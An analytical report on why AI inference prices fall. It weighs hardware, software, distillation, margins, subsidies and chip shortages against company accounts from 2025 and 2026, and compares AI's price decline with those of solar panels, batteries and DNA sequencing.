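### Gundlach's decomposition

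Gundlach and colleagues tried to divide the fall in price among hardware, software and competition. They start from open-weight models because anyone can host them, so competition should keep their price near the cost of serving them, and any fall in that price should reflect better technology. Dividing this fall by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves the share due to software. If prices across all models fall faster than open-weight prices, the difference should come from closed companies cutting their margins.

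| Yearly factor, models on the price-performance frontier | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.32 | 11.66 |
| Price fall, open-weight models | 4.60 | 4.68 |
| Hardware (a 30% cost cut, or 1 ÷ 0.7) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Software (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Remainder (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.15 | 2.49 |

The last three rows multiply to give the top row (for GPQA Diamond, 1.43 × 3.22 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3). On a log scale, software accounts for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond, hardware for 21% and the remainder for 9%. On AIME, the shares are 48%, 15% and 37%.

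The paper describes the remainder as the rate for closed models divided by the rate for open models, but its tables have no row for closed models alone. The numerator covers all models, including open ones, so the remainder probably understates how much faster closed models got cheaper.

#### Whether open-weight prices track cost

The lowest price from any host is a sensible estimate of cost, but hosts also compete on speed. When a reader of the draft questioned the use of prices to estimate cost, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT agreed that many hosts set prices with fast responses in mind, and hoped that choosing the cheapest would limit the problem. The lowest price can also fall below cost. The group dropped listings with a price of zero, which it took to be promotions. It also dropped price rises caused by cheap hosts abandoning old models rather than by any change in technology.

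The choice of models matters more than any of this. The threefold software gain holds for open-weight models on the price-performance frontier. Across all 72 open-weight observations on GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score fell 1.21-fold a year, which is less than the assumed hardware gain. That leaves a software factor of 0.85, as if software had got worse. On AIME, the software factor is 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers aim for speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't test, which is reasonable, but it means the threefold figure describes only the best-value open models.

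The draft instead compared current prices for models of different ages, so every host had access to the same chips and no hardware correction was necessary. With quality measured by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a regression on open models gave a rate of 3- to 4-fold a year, and following only the record-low prices gave about 12-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also describe their threefold gain as similar to that of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured energy use and found a 3.1-fold software gain "from 2023-2025". If the 3.1-fold gain took two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

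#### Whether hardware still improves by 30% a year

The hardware factor of 1.43 assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year. But the Epoch AI analysis behind it is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which is a factor of 1.30. Correcting this raises the software factor on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 instead lowers it to 3.1. Both changes are small compared with the interval for the open-weight price fall, which runs from 2.2 to 9.6.

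The assumption is weaker after November 2025, when the data end. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. Some customers renewed contracts from two or three years earlier at the original rate, though most analysts had expected the chips to lose value quickly. Server makers also raised their prices by more than their own costs rose, which a series built on launch prices doesn't capture.

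If rents rose 38% over a year and the other two factors stayed as they were on GPQA Diamond, prices at a host that kept the same chips would fall 2.7-fold instead of 5.3-fold. Demand for chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Token prices nevertheless fell in 2026 while rents rose, so cheaper chips did not cause the fall. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, credits cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

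#### Whether the remainder is competition

A company charges the same token prices for chemistry questions as for competition mathematics, so if OpenAI cut its margin, the cost of running GPQA Diamond and AIME would fall by the same factor. A pure competition effect should therefore be about the same size on both benchmarks, unless the samples contain very different models. The estimates are 1.15 on one and 2.49 on the other.

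Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics. OpenAI released o1 before any open-weight model had comparable reasoning, and the first gains from reinforcement learning were largest on problems like those on the AIME. Closed-model developers might also have learned to reach the same answers with fewer tokens, which would lower the cost of a run even if prices and margins stayed the same. The remainder would include both effects.

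It could also be noise. Treating the all-model and open-weight estimates as independent gives a 90% interval for the remainder of about 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 to 8 on AIME. The two samples share many models, so the true intervals are probably narrower, but a remainder of 1, which would mean no competition effect, is hard to rule out on either benchmark.

A rival decomposition, in Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), attributes 103.7% of the fall in inference costs to a residual and −0.9% to chips. The residual is whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained. Du interprets it as software and architectural innovation, but it would also include shrinking margins. Du also finds that competition replaced technology as the driver of price cuts in May 2024, which is hard to reconcile with software explaining the whole decline.

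The combined open-weight rate of about 4.6-fold a year is the most useful component because it needs no assumption about chips. The split between software and hardware is believable for 2024 and 2025, but the competition factor is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

### Distillation

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, so their threefold software gain mixes new techniques with copying, a problem that better data wouldn't fix.

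To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of questions and has a stronger model, the teacher, answer them with its reasoning written out. The developer discards wrong answers where it can check them, then trains a smaller model, the student, to predict the teacher's text token by token. This is much cheaper than producing the ability from scratch, because the teacher's developer paid for reinforcement learning in which most attempts failed, while the student trains mainly on the ones that worked.

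A company distilling its own model can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carries far more information than the text alone. A rival buying access usually gets only text, and often sees only a summary of the teacher's reasoning.

Successful distillation lets a small model do what previously required a large one, so the price of that capability drops steeply even though the best available performance hasn't changed. A price series can't show whether a cheap new model came from a better method, which a company could apply to a larger model, or from imitating a model already on sale.

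This difference has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose copying accounted for half of the 3.2-fold annual software gain on a logarithmic scale, leaving 1.8-fold a year from methods that transfer to frontier developers. Over two years, those methods would make a frontier developer 3.2 times as efficient, but a forecaster who treated the whole gain as transferable would expect 10 times.

#### How much of the price fall is copying

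No one has measured distillation's share directly, but price trends offer some indirect evidence. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Better chips and serving software cut the cost of old and new capabilities more or less alike, so they can't account for this 16-fold difference. The faster early decline must come from changes that happen soon after a capability appears. Possible causes include rivals distilling the new model, shorter reasoning, and the fading of the early price premium that Roodman and Bye suggest.

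The same ambiguity affects Gundlach and colleagues' score bands. They mention distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons why the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year. In the middle band, between 40% and 60%, prices dropped suddenly across all models taken together, but not among open-weight models alone. They attribute the drop to competition, because a new technique should also have lowered open-weight prices.

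There is also good evidence that copying isn't the full explanation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes three techniques DeepSeek used to build V3, the best open pre-trained model of its time, with a tenth of the computing used for the next best, Llama 3. One shrinks the cache the model must reread for every token, and another is a refined mixture-of-experts design. These two make a model of a given size cheaper to run, whatever text it trained on. Distillation could still partly explain why a model of that size scored so well.

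Prices fall about as steeply when a company distils its own largest model into a cheap one as when a rival does. But if a company distils a model it hasn't released, an unusually strong small model at a low price could be the first public sign that a better large one exists. This would be an early warning only until the company released the larger model, and outsiders would have to rule out every other explanation for the small model's strength.

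#### Benchmarks and ordinary use

Denain says in the Epoch AI reply to Ord that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. If so, part of the fast fall in costs may be an artifact of the tests. He gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible. Developers choose which questions the teacher model answers. Short problems with checkable answers are the easiest to collect, and most benchmarks contain the same kind of problem. A student model trained on them has seen much less of how the teacher recovers from a mistake two hours into a job.

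Even a modest overstatement of a distilled model's ability would badly distort price comparisons. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, spending ten times as much on GPQA Diamond is associated with a score 0.57 logits higher. At that rate, a distilled model that scores 75% but performs in practice like a 65% model would look about seven times cheaper than it is. This difference is larger than the average fall in price over a year on the same benchmark.

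### How closely open models follow

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA, MMLU and LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes between chatbots. The LMArena result is the most convincing of these because the votes have no answer key to train on. But they reflect short conversations more than long tasks, so the lag in agent work is probably longer.

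By August 2026 the strongest open-weight models were too large to run on home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Quilici and colleagues estimate is in the same range as Anthropic's Fable 5, and doesn't fit on a server with eight B200 chips. Competing hosts still sell access to such models at close to cost, which puts pressure on closed companies' prices.

Epoch AI thinks the short lag pushes leading companies to keep building better models, because they can't hold a market with a fixed level of capability. If so, cheap follower models indirectly speed up frontier progress. But the lag is a poor measure of that progress, because it shrinks both when followers get better at copying and when leaders slow down. In either case, last year's best performance becomes cheap sooner.

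## Margins, subsidies and shortages

A seller that halves its costs doesn't have to lower its prices, and a seller whose costs haven't changed can still cut them. The gross margin connects the two:

price = serving cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

With a margin of 80%, a company charges five times what it spends on serving a customer. Between any two dates, the fall in its price is the fall in its costs multiplied by the effect of any change in margin:

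old price ÷ new price = (old cost ÷ new cost) × (1 − new margin) ÷ (1 − old margin)

### How much a margin can explain

Eliminating an 80% margin cuts a company's price fivefold, and the company can do that only once. Epoch AI's rate of price decline for a fixed level of performance, 13-fold a year, compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. If every seller had started with an 80% margin and ended with none, serving costs would still have had to fall about 440-fold. On a log scale, the lost margin would account for 21% of the price decline, or 39% if the starting margin had been 95%.

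Over a single year, the same fivefold cut would account for 63% of a 13-fold price fall, measured on a log scale. Changes in margins can therefore explain most of a price decline over a few months but little of one over five years.

Investors' money allows a company to keep cutting prices after its margin reaches zero. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving and that private lenders fund the gap. If so, threshold studies would include prices from sellers that are losing money on purpose. But the losses would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole trend. A company that started with an 80% margin and cut its price 2,200-fold while its costs stayed the same would spend about $440 on serving for every dollar of revenue.

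A subsidy that covers a constant share of serving cost doesn't produce a price trend. If a company always sells at half its serving cost, its prices fall as fast as its costs do. For prices to fall faster than costs, the subsidy has to cover a larger share every year.

Rising margins can also slow the fall in prices. The economist DeLong, reconstructing a SemiAnalysis estimate, reports that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. If its serving costs had fallen tenfold over that year, its prices would have fallen less than fivefold (10 × 0.30 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 4.8). A forecaster working from prices would then have underestimated the technical progress by about half.

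### Estimating the cost of serving

Few companies publish what a token costs them, so outsiders estimate it. The simplest method is to compare their prices with those of open-weight models. If several hosts sell an open model for $10 per million output tokens and a closed company charges $50 for a model of the same size, the closed company's margin is probably at least 80%. This estimate depends on knowing the closed model's size, which companies don't disclose.

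A second method starts from the chips. *Inference economics of language models*, which Ege Erdil wrote, models how fast a chip can do the arithmetic and move the data for each token. Epoch AI checked a similar model against 111 measured runs and found that real chips reach about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed. After this correction, Epoch AI has its rack of 72 Nvidia chips producing about 400,000 output tokens a second for short requests. Dividing the rent by the output gives the cost:

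| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output of one rack (tokens per second) | Cost per million output tokens, at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400,000 | $0.20 |
| 25,000 | about 120,000 | $0.67 |
| 128,000 | about 10,000 | $8.00 |

The $4 rent is an assumption, and the last two rows scale the rack's output in proportion to Epoch AI's worldwide estimates. They include the cost of processing all the input from scratch, so an agent that reuses its cache costs much less. But the calculation assumes the rack is never idle, and a seller whose racks are busy half the time pays twice as much per token.

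DeepSeek is one of the few companies that have published their own figures. In March 2025 it reported the cost and potential revenue of serving its V3 and R1 models for one day. It used an average of 227 servers with eight chips each, which cost $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices, those tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek reported that this would be a profit of 545% of cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5% of revenue.

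DeepSeek's real margin was much lower than its list prices imply. It charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. It also lent spare servers to its researchers at night and left those servers out of the cost of serving. The figures are good evidence that a list price can be more than six times the cost of running the machines, but they are a poor guide to what DeepSeek earned.

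### Anthropic's filing and OpenAI's accounts

Company accounts should settle the matter, but they rarely separate the cost of answering customers from the cost of building the next model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, is dated October 26. A week later, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company added its third-quarter results. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investor research firm, gives most of the figures in this table:

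| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure, for all purposes | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue left after all compute | 52% | 42% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Operating margin | 8% | −3% |

The operating margin counts every running cost, including staff. The adjusted version leaves out shares given to employees and non-cash charitable donations. The 52% and 42% figures count only compute costs, including compute for Anthropic's research and training, so Sacra warns that they are not gross margins. The true gross margin should be higher, unless Anthropic has large serving costs besides compute.

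Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That looks too low, because Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left that quarter even after paying for all its training.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, written about the original filing, gives the highest figure. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of the year, so an 85% margin must leave out most of that spending. If 85% is the margin on serving customers over those six months, serving cost about $2.4 billion and the other $6.5 billion of compute spending went to research and training. At SemiAnalysis's 70%, serving would have cost about $4.9 billion. At either margin, Anthropic charged at least three times what its tokens cost to produce.

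The best figures for OpenAI come from leaked audited accounts for 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion and an operating margin of −160%. These costs include training and staff, so the margin should be compared with Anthropic's operating margin, not its 85% figure.

### Who pays for the losses

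Losses of this size underlie a common objection to price trends. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors let AI companies run at a loss, and he expected the price curve to be much flatter if it included those losses.

A company's loss subsidises its customers only if it charges them less than it costs to serve them. A company with $10 million of revenue that spends $4 million on serving and $9 million on training loses $3 million, but each sale brings in more than it costs, and the company would lose $9 million if it stopped selling. A company with the same revenue that spends $12 million on serving and $1 million on training also loses $3 million, but it is subsidising its customers and loses more with every sale.

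Anthropic's finances in 2025 resembled the first company's. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note*, which collects leaked figures, gives it $4.5 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 40% and $4.1 billion of training costs. If those figures are right, Anthropic made $1.8 billion on serving and spent more than twice that on training. By June 2026, the analyst Evans (2026) thought that inference clearly had a positive gross margin but that the industry was still far from working out its pricing.

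One can still run Lehr's test by calculating how much more a company would have had to charge, with the same sales, to cover all its costs, including training. Epoch AI, using projections reported by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 loss at $5.2 billion before depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Prices 2.2 times as high would have covered that loss. In the third quarter of 2026, prices 3% higher would have been enough to cover costs. Adding the losses back therefore makes Anthropic's prices fall about twice as fast over that period, the opposite of what Lehr expected.

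For OpenAI in 2025, the multiple was 2.6. Even if OpenAI had been breaking even three years earlier, removing the gap that opened since then would reduce a 2,200-fold fall to about 850-fold.

Investors' money also pays for the research that makes the next model cheaper to run. If that funding stopped, prices could stay as low as they are today, because hosts would still sell open-weight models at close to cost, but they would probably fall more slowly from then on.

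Anthropic has needed less of that money than its headline losses suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its $80 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 did not make tokens cheaper for customers, because it came almost entirely from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which became more expensive to honour as the company's value rose.

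None of these accounts would show a subsidy from the cloud companies that sell computing to AI labs and also own parts of them. Google is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, a major shareholder. A supplier that hopes to profit from its shares could sell computing below the market price, which would make the lab's serving cost look lower than it is. Nobody has shown that this happens on a scale that would change the trend.

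### Flat-rate subscriptions

List prices don't show what subscribers pay. Anthropic charges individuals $20, $100 or $200 a month for plans with different usage allowances. A subscriber who runs coding agents all day can use tokens worth far more than $200 at list price, while another on the same plan uses very few.

The company starts to lose money on a subscriber when

usage at list price > monthly fee ÷ (1 − gross margin at list price)

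With a 50% margin at list prices, the $200 plan loses money on anyone who uses more than $400 of tokens a month. With an 85% margin, the break-even point is about $1,330. Suppose the margin is 80% and one subscriber in ten uses $2,000 of tokens a month, while the others use $50 each. The heavy user pays a tenth of the list price and costs the company $400 to serve. But the ten subscribers together pay $2,000 and cost $490, so the plan earns a margin of about 75%.

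In this example, light users subsidize the heavy one. New agents could turn many light users into heavy ones without any change in the posted fee. The company could respond by shrinking the allowances, a price rise that would not appear in any index. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan avoids the problem by charging a fee per seat and billing usage at the same rates as everyone else's.

Sacra's breakdown of Anthropic's revenue limits how much investors can be subsidizing subscriptions. In the first nine months of 2026, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21% of revenue, and usage-based sales brought in $26.3 billion. Usage-based sales were 1.4 times the $18.8 billion the company spent on all its compute, including subscribers' tokens and every training run. If subscribers do get tokens below cost, usage-based customers are funding them.

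### The price cuts of July to October 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices faster than at any time that year. Woolf lists the changes, shown here as dollars per million tokens of input, output and cached input:

| Date | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (for three months) | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
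| September 1 | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| September 22 | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

Only the first two rows show price cuts to a model already on sale, so a matched-model index would miss the rest. It would also miss Anthropic's decision on August 10 to keep Claude Sonnet 5 at its launch price of $2 and $10 instead of raising it as planned.

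#### Cheaper serving

Anthropic said the price of Opus 5.5 reflects that the model needs less compute to serve than Opus 5. Woolf estimates that the new prices, including the cheaper cache, lower a buyer's total cost by 40% to 60%.

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% 34 days after announcing it, and cheaper serving is a poor explanation for the cut. The model was the same, and presumably so were the chips. OpenAI may have found a better way to run Luna in those five weeks, but a general improvement in serving should also have lowered the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI did not change Sol's price for another three weeks.

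#### A lower margin

If Luna's serving cost didn't change, OpenAI needed a margin of at least 80% at the old price to avoid selling at a loss at the new one:

| Margin at the old price | Margin at the new price, same serving cost | Margin at the new price, serving cost halved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −50% | 25% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% |

A starting margin of 80% or 90% is plausible for a small model, given DeepSeek's 84.5% margin at list prices. OpenAI then halved the price again in September with GPT-6 Luna. Either July's price still left some margin, the new model costs at most half as much to run, or OpenAI was willing to lose money on it. Margins alone could explain both price cuts only if OpenAI started at 90% or more.

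#### Competition from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Luna launched two months later at about seven times the input price and 21 times the output price. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with the July cut, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. OpenAI cut Luna's price first and by the most because Luna had the cheapest rivals.

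The September cuts look more like a contest between the two American companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the same day, each priced below its predecessor. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers in a month when a new model comes out.

Competition and a lower margin can both explain a price cut, because competition is usually the reason a company accepts a lower margin. Lower serving costs can also be part of the explanation, since a company whose costs have dropped can afford to compete on price.

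#### Weak demand

Phillips reports that token spending by the businesses Ramp tracks was flat in August and September, although their usage kept rising. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Companies facing slower sales might cut prices to fill machines they have already paid for. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has long commitments to suppliers but customers who can leave at any time. OpenAI is in a similar position. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget.

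The timing doesn't fit well, though. The flat months came after the Luna cut, and an 80% price cut lowers spending unless customers buy at least five times as many tokens. A company short of customers also wouldn't rent extra machines at a premium, as Anthropic did that quarter. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on unpopular versions of Opus, data-retention rules on Fable, a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra and perhaps the season.

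Anthropic's own accounts show that its price cuts had cost it little by the end of September. It estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Over the same period, the share of revenue left after compute costs fell from 52% to 42%. With the extra $600 million and the same compute bill, that share would have been 44%, so lower prices account for two points of the fall. The other eight came from compute spending growing faster than sales. Most of Anthropic's cuts took effect in September, so the fourth quarter will show more of their effect.

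The evidence fits shrinking margins for GPT-5.6 Luna and a mix of lower serving costs and competition for the other models. Falling average prices exaggerate both effects, because averages also fall when buyers switch to cheaper models and agents reuse cached text. Silicon Data's index of token prices, which Phillips also cites, fell 54% from late May to October.

The Luna price cut shows that prices can mislead forecasters about when progress happened. The model's capabilities were the same on July 31 as on July 29, but anyone fitting a line through its price would record nearly two thirds of a year's normal progress in a day.

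### When chips are scarce

A shortage should have the opposite effect. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, the ratio of token demand to production capacity grows about 2.9-fold every year. The date when demand reaches capacity is much less certain. Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the prompts. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

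If supply was 20 billion and demand 4 billion, demand would catch up in about a year and a half. If demand was only 200 million, it would take more than four years. For the long prompts that agents send, the high estimate of demand was already eight times what the chips could supply. Epoch AI expected a crunch to raise the price of the best models for those willing to pay, while everyone else moved to smaller ones. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) had already reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies were set to spend nearly $700 billion on new capacity that year.

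Token prices fell by about half over the following months, even as the shortage raised sellers' costs. Chip rents had already risen sharply by March. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, just over half of its compute bill, and told investors that such compute costs "significantly more" than compute bought on multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, describes the result as a return to operating losses despite record revenue. In terms of the margin formula, serving costs per chip-hour rose while sellers lowered prices. Better software and smaller models offset part of the difference, and the rest reduced margins.

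According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of AI chip component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. At that share, a 50% rise in the price of memory would raise component costs by about 32%. The increase would affect long agent sessions most, because they have the largest caches. Smaller models ease the memory shortage considerably. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

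More supply is coming, but on uncertain terms. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for compute, with roughly half due before 2031. About $214 billion of that depends on conditions such as partners finding finance or finishing their buildings, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business report on the company's filing. If lenders pull back, the capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more.

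Whether a rising price is evidence of greater capability depends on why it rises. More expensive memory raises the cost of a token without making any model better, but rents can also rise because models have become more useful. Woolf dates the rapid growth of coding agents to November 2025, and rents rose over the next few months. Evans reports that Uber had spent its entire AI coding budget for the year by the middle of 2026. It had presumably set that budget before the agents worked well. In that episode rents lagged capability, and a forecaster watching them would have noticed the improvement in March, about four months after programmers did.

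Chip rents could rise before a gain in capability becomes public. The companies bidding for chips have seen models that the public hasn't, and they may bid unusually high because of a private result. But a company may also bid high because it fears that rivals will buy the chips first, or because its existing customers are using more than it planned for. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell which reason applies.

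A shortage may also affect capability directly. After a 38% rise in chip rents, like the one up to March 2026, the same budget buys 28% less computing, and chips serving customers can't be used for training. High chip prices could therefore come before slower progress at the frontier, even when earlier progress created the demand that raised them.

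## Earlier technologies whose prices misled forecasters

Companies have sold AI inference for only about five years. Solar panels, batteries and computer chips have decades of price history, long enough to compare what people predicted from those prices with what happened.

### Epoch AI's comparison

Roodman and Bye found that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. These multiples must compare rates on a logarithmic scale. Dividing AI's yearly factor of 13 by 18 would give batteries a factor below 1, meaning that they were getting more expensive. Converted back, the multiples imply these rates:

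| Technology | Price fall per year | Years to become 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 92% | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 4 |
| Computing | 35% | 6 |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 18 |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 5% | 54 |

The ranking depends partly on the period each average covers. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2025) reproduces the US National Human Genome Research Institute's cost series, which runs from 2001 to 2022 and includes several slow years. Epoch AI's detailed price data for AI cover about three years. In sequencing's best three years, from October 2007 to October 2010, the institute's cost per human genome fell from about $7.1 million to $29,000, or 6.3-fold a year. Compared with those three years, AI's lead shrinks from four times to 1.4 times. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of a genome fell 21-fold,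 faster than AI's average.

Differences in units are a bigger problem. A kilowatt-hour was the same amount of energy in 1973 as in 1900, and a base pair of DNA is the same whichever machine reads it. AI's unit is a score on a test, and two models with the same score can differ greatly on other tasks. Epoch AI also tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while the sequencing series gives the costs of particular laboratories. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for comparing AI's price with that of other technologies.

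Changes in quality also complicate price comparisons for older technologies, though less than for AI. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes electricity as a favourable case for such comparisons, but making it cleaner and safer has raised the cost of coal and nuclear power. Television sets are an unfavourable case because they have improved so much. AI is more like television sets than electricity, so the claim that nothing else has ever become cheaper so fast is plausible but can't be exact.

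### Solar panels and the silicon shortage

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980, the price of solar panels fell by an average of about 10% a year, but it hardly fell between roughly 2004 and 2008. Makers of panels and computer chips were competing for purified silicon, whose spot price rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400. Panels stayed at $3 to $4 a watt, although manufacturers were using less silicon per watt and building larger factories. When new silicon plants opened, several years of savings reached buyers at once, and panel prices fell about 25% a year until 2013.

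Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. The flat prices of the 2000s can't be the only reason the projections were too low, since many of the models behind them also set a minimum cost for solar.

A forecast that used the whole price record did much better. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a constant yearly percentage fall to solar costs from 1977 to 2009. Nagy and colleagues noted that costs had recently risen, partly because of materials, and that industry experts expected the rise to be brief. They forecast a 2020 cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for home systems, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and about two thirds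 of that, or 4 cents, for industrial systems. The International Renewable Energy Agency's average for new large plants in 2020 was 5.7 cents.

AI could repeat the solar pattern, since chips and memory are now scarce. Zhu's quality-adjusted index was flat in the first seven months of 2026, while chip rents were high, and large price cuts followed. But a shortage can hide less progress in AI than it did in solar, because a panel maker needs silicon for every watt, whereas an AI company can release a smaller model within months that needs less computing per answer.

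### Batteries in 2022

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, surveys the price of lithium-ion battery packs every year. In 2021 it expected the average to fall below $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2024. Instead the price rose 7% in 2022, to $151, the first increase in a survey that goes back to 2010. Lithium had become about ten times more expensive in under two years. BloombergNEF then forecast a price of $152 for 2023 and no price below $100 until 2026.

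Lithium prices collapsed during 2023, and pack prices fell to $139 that year, $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025. The 2021 forecast was too low because forecasters did not foresee the lithium shortage, and the forecast for 2023 was too high because they assumed the shortage would last. Extrapolating the 7% rise would have given a price of about $185 in 2025.

A shock of that size would be hard to see in AI prices. Battery packs in 2022 cost about 23% more than their usual 13% yearly decline implied. The same shock would turn a 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices into a 10.5-fold fall. Raw materials matter much more to a product that improves slowly, so it would take a much larger shock than the one that interrupted the decline in battery prices to make AI prices at fixed performance rise for a whole year.

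### DNA sequencing and the medicine it promised

Sequencing costs dropped after 2007 because the National Human Genome Research Institute's laboratories switched from a method that read DNA fragments in small batches to machines that read millions at once. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 920-fold, or 5.5-fold a year. In January 2012, Life Technologies, which made sequencing machines, said a new one would read a human genome for $1,000 by the end of the year. The institute's figure was still $6,600 that October and first came close to $1,000 in late 2015.

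Extending the trend would have been a much worse mistake. If the cost had kept falling 5.5-fold a year, a genome would have cost about $46 by October 2014, but the actual cost was $5,700. From 2011 to 2022 the cost fell only 1.3-fold a year on average. A single change of method had produced most of the earlier fall, and for years afterwards Illumina sold most of the machines and had little reason to cut prices quickly. Technical progress has continued. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025) describes a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start each run.

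The medical forecasts were less accurate than the cost forecasts. When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the public project, wrote that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. By then sequencing a genome cost less than a thousandth of what it had in 2001.

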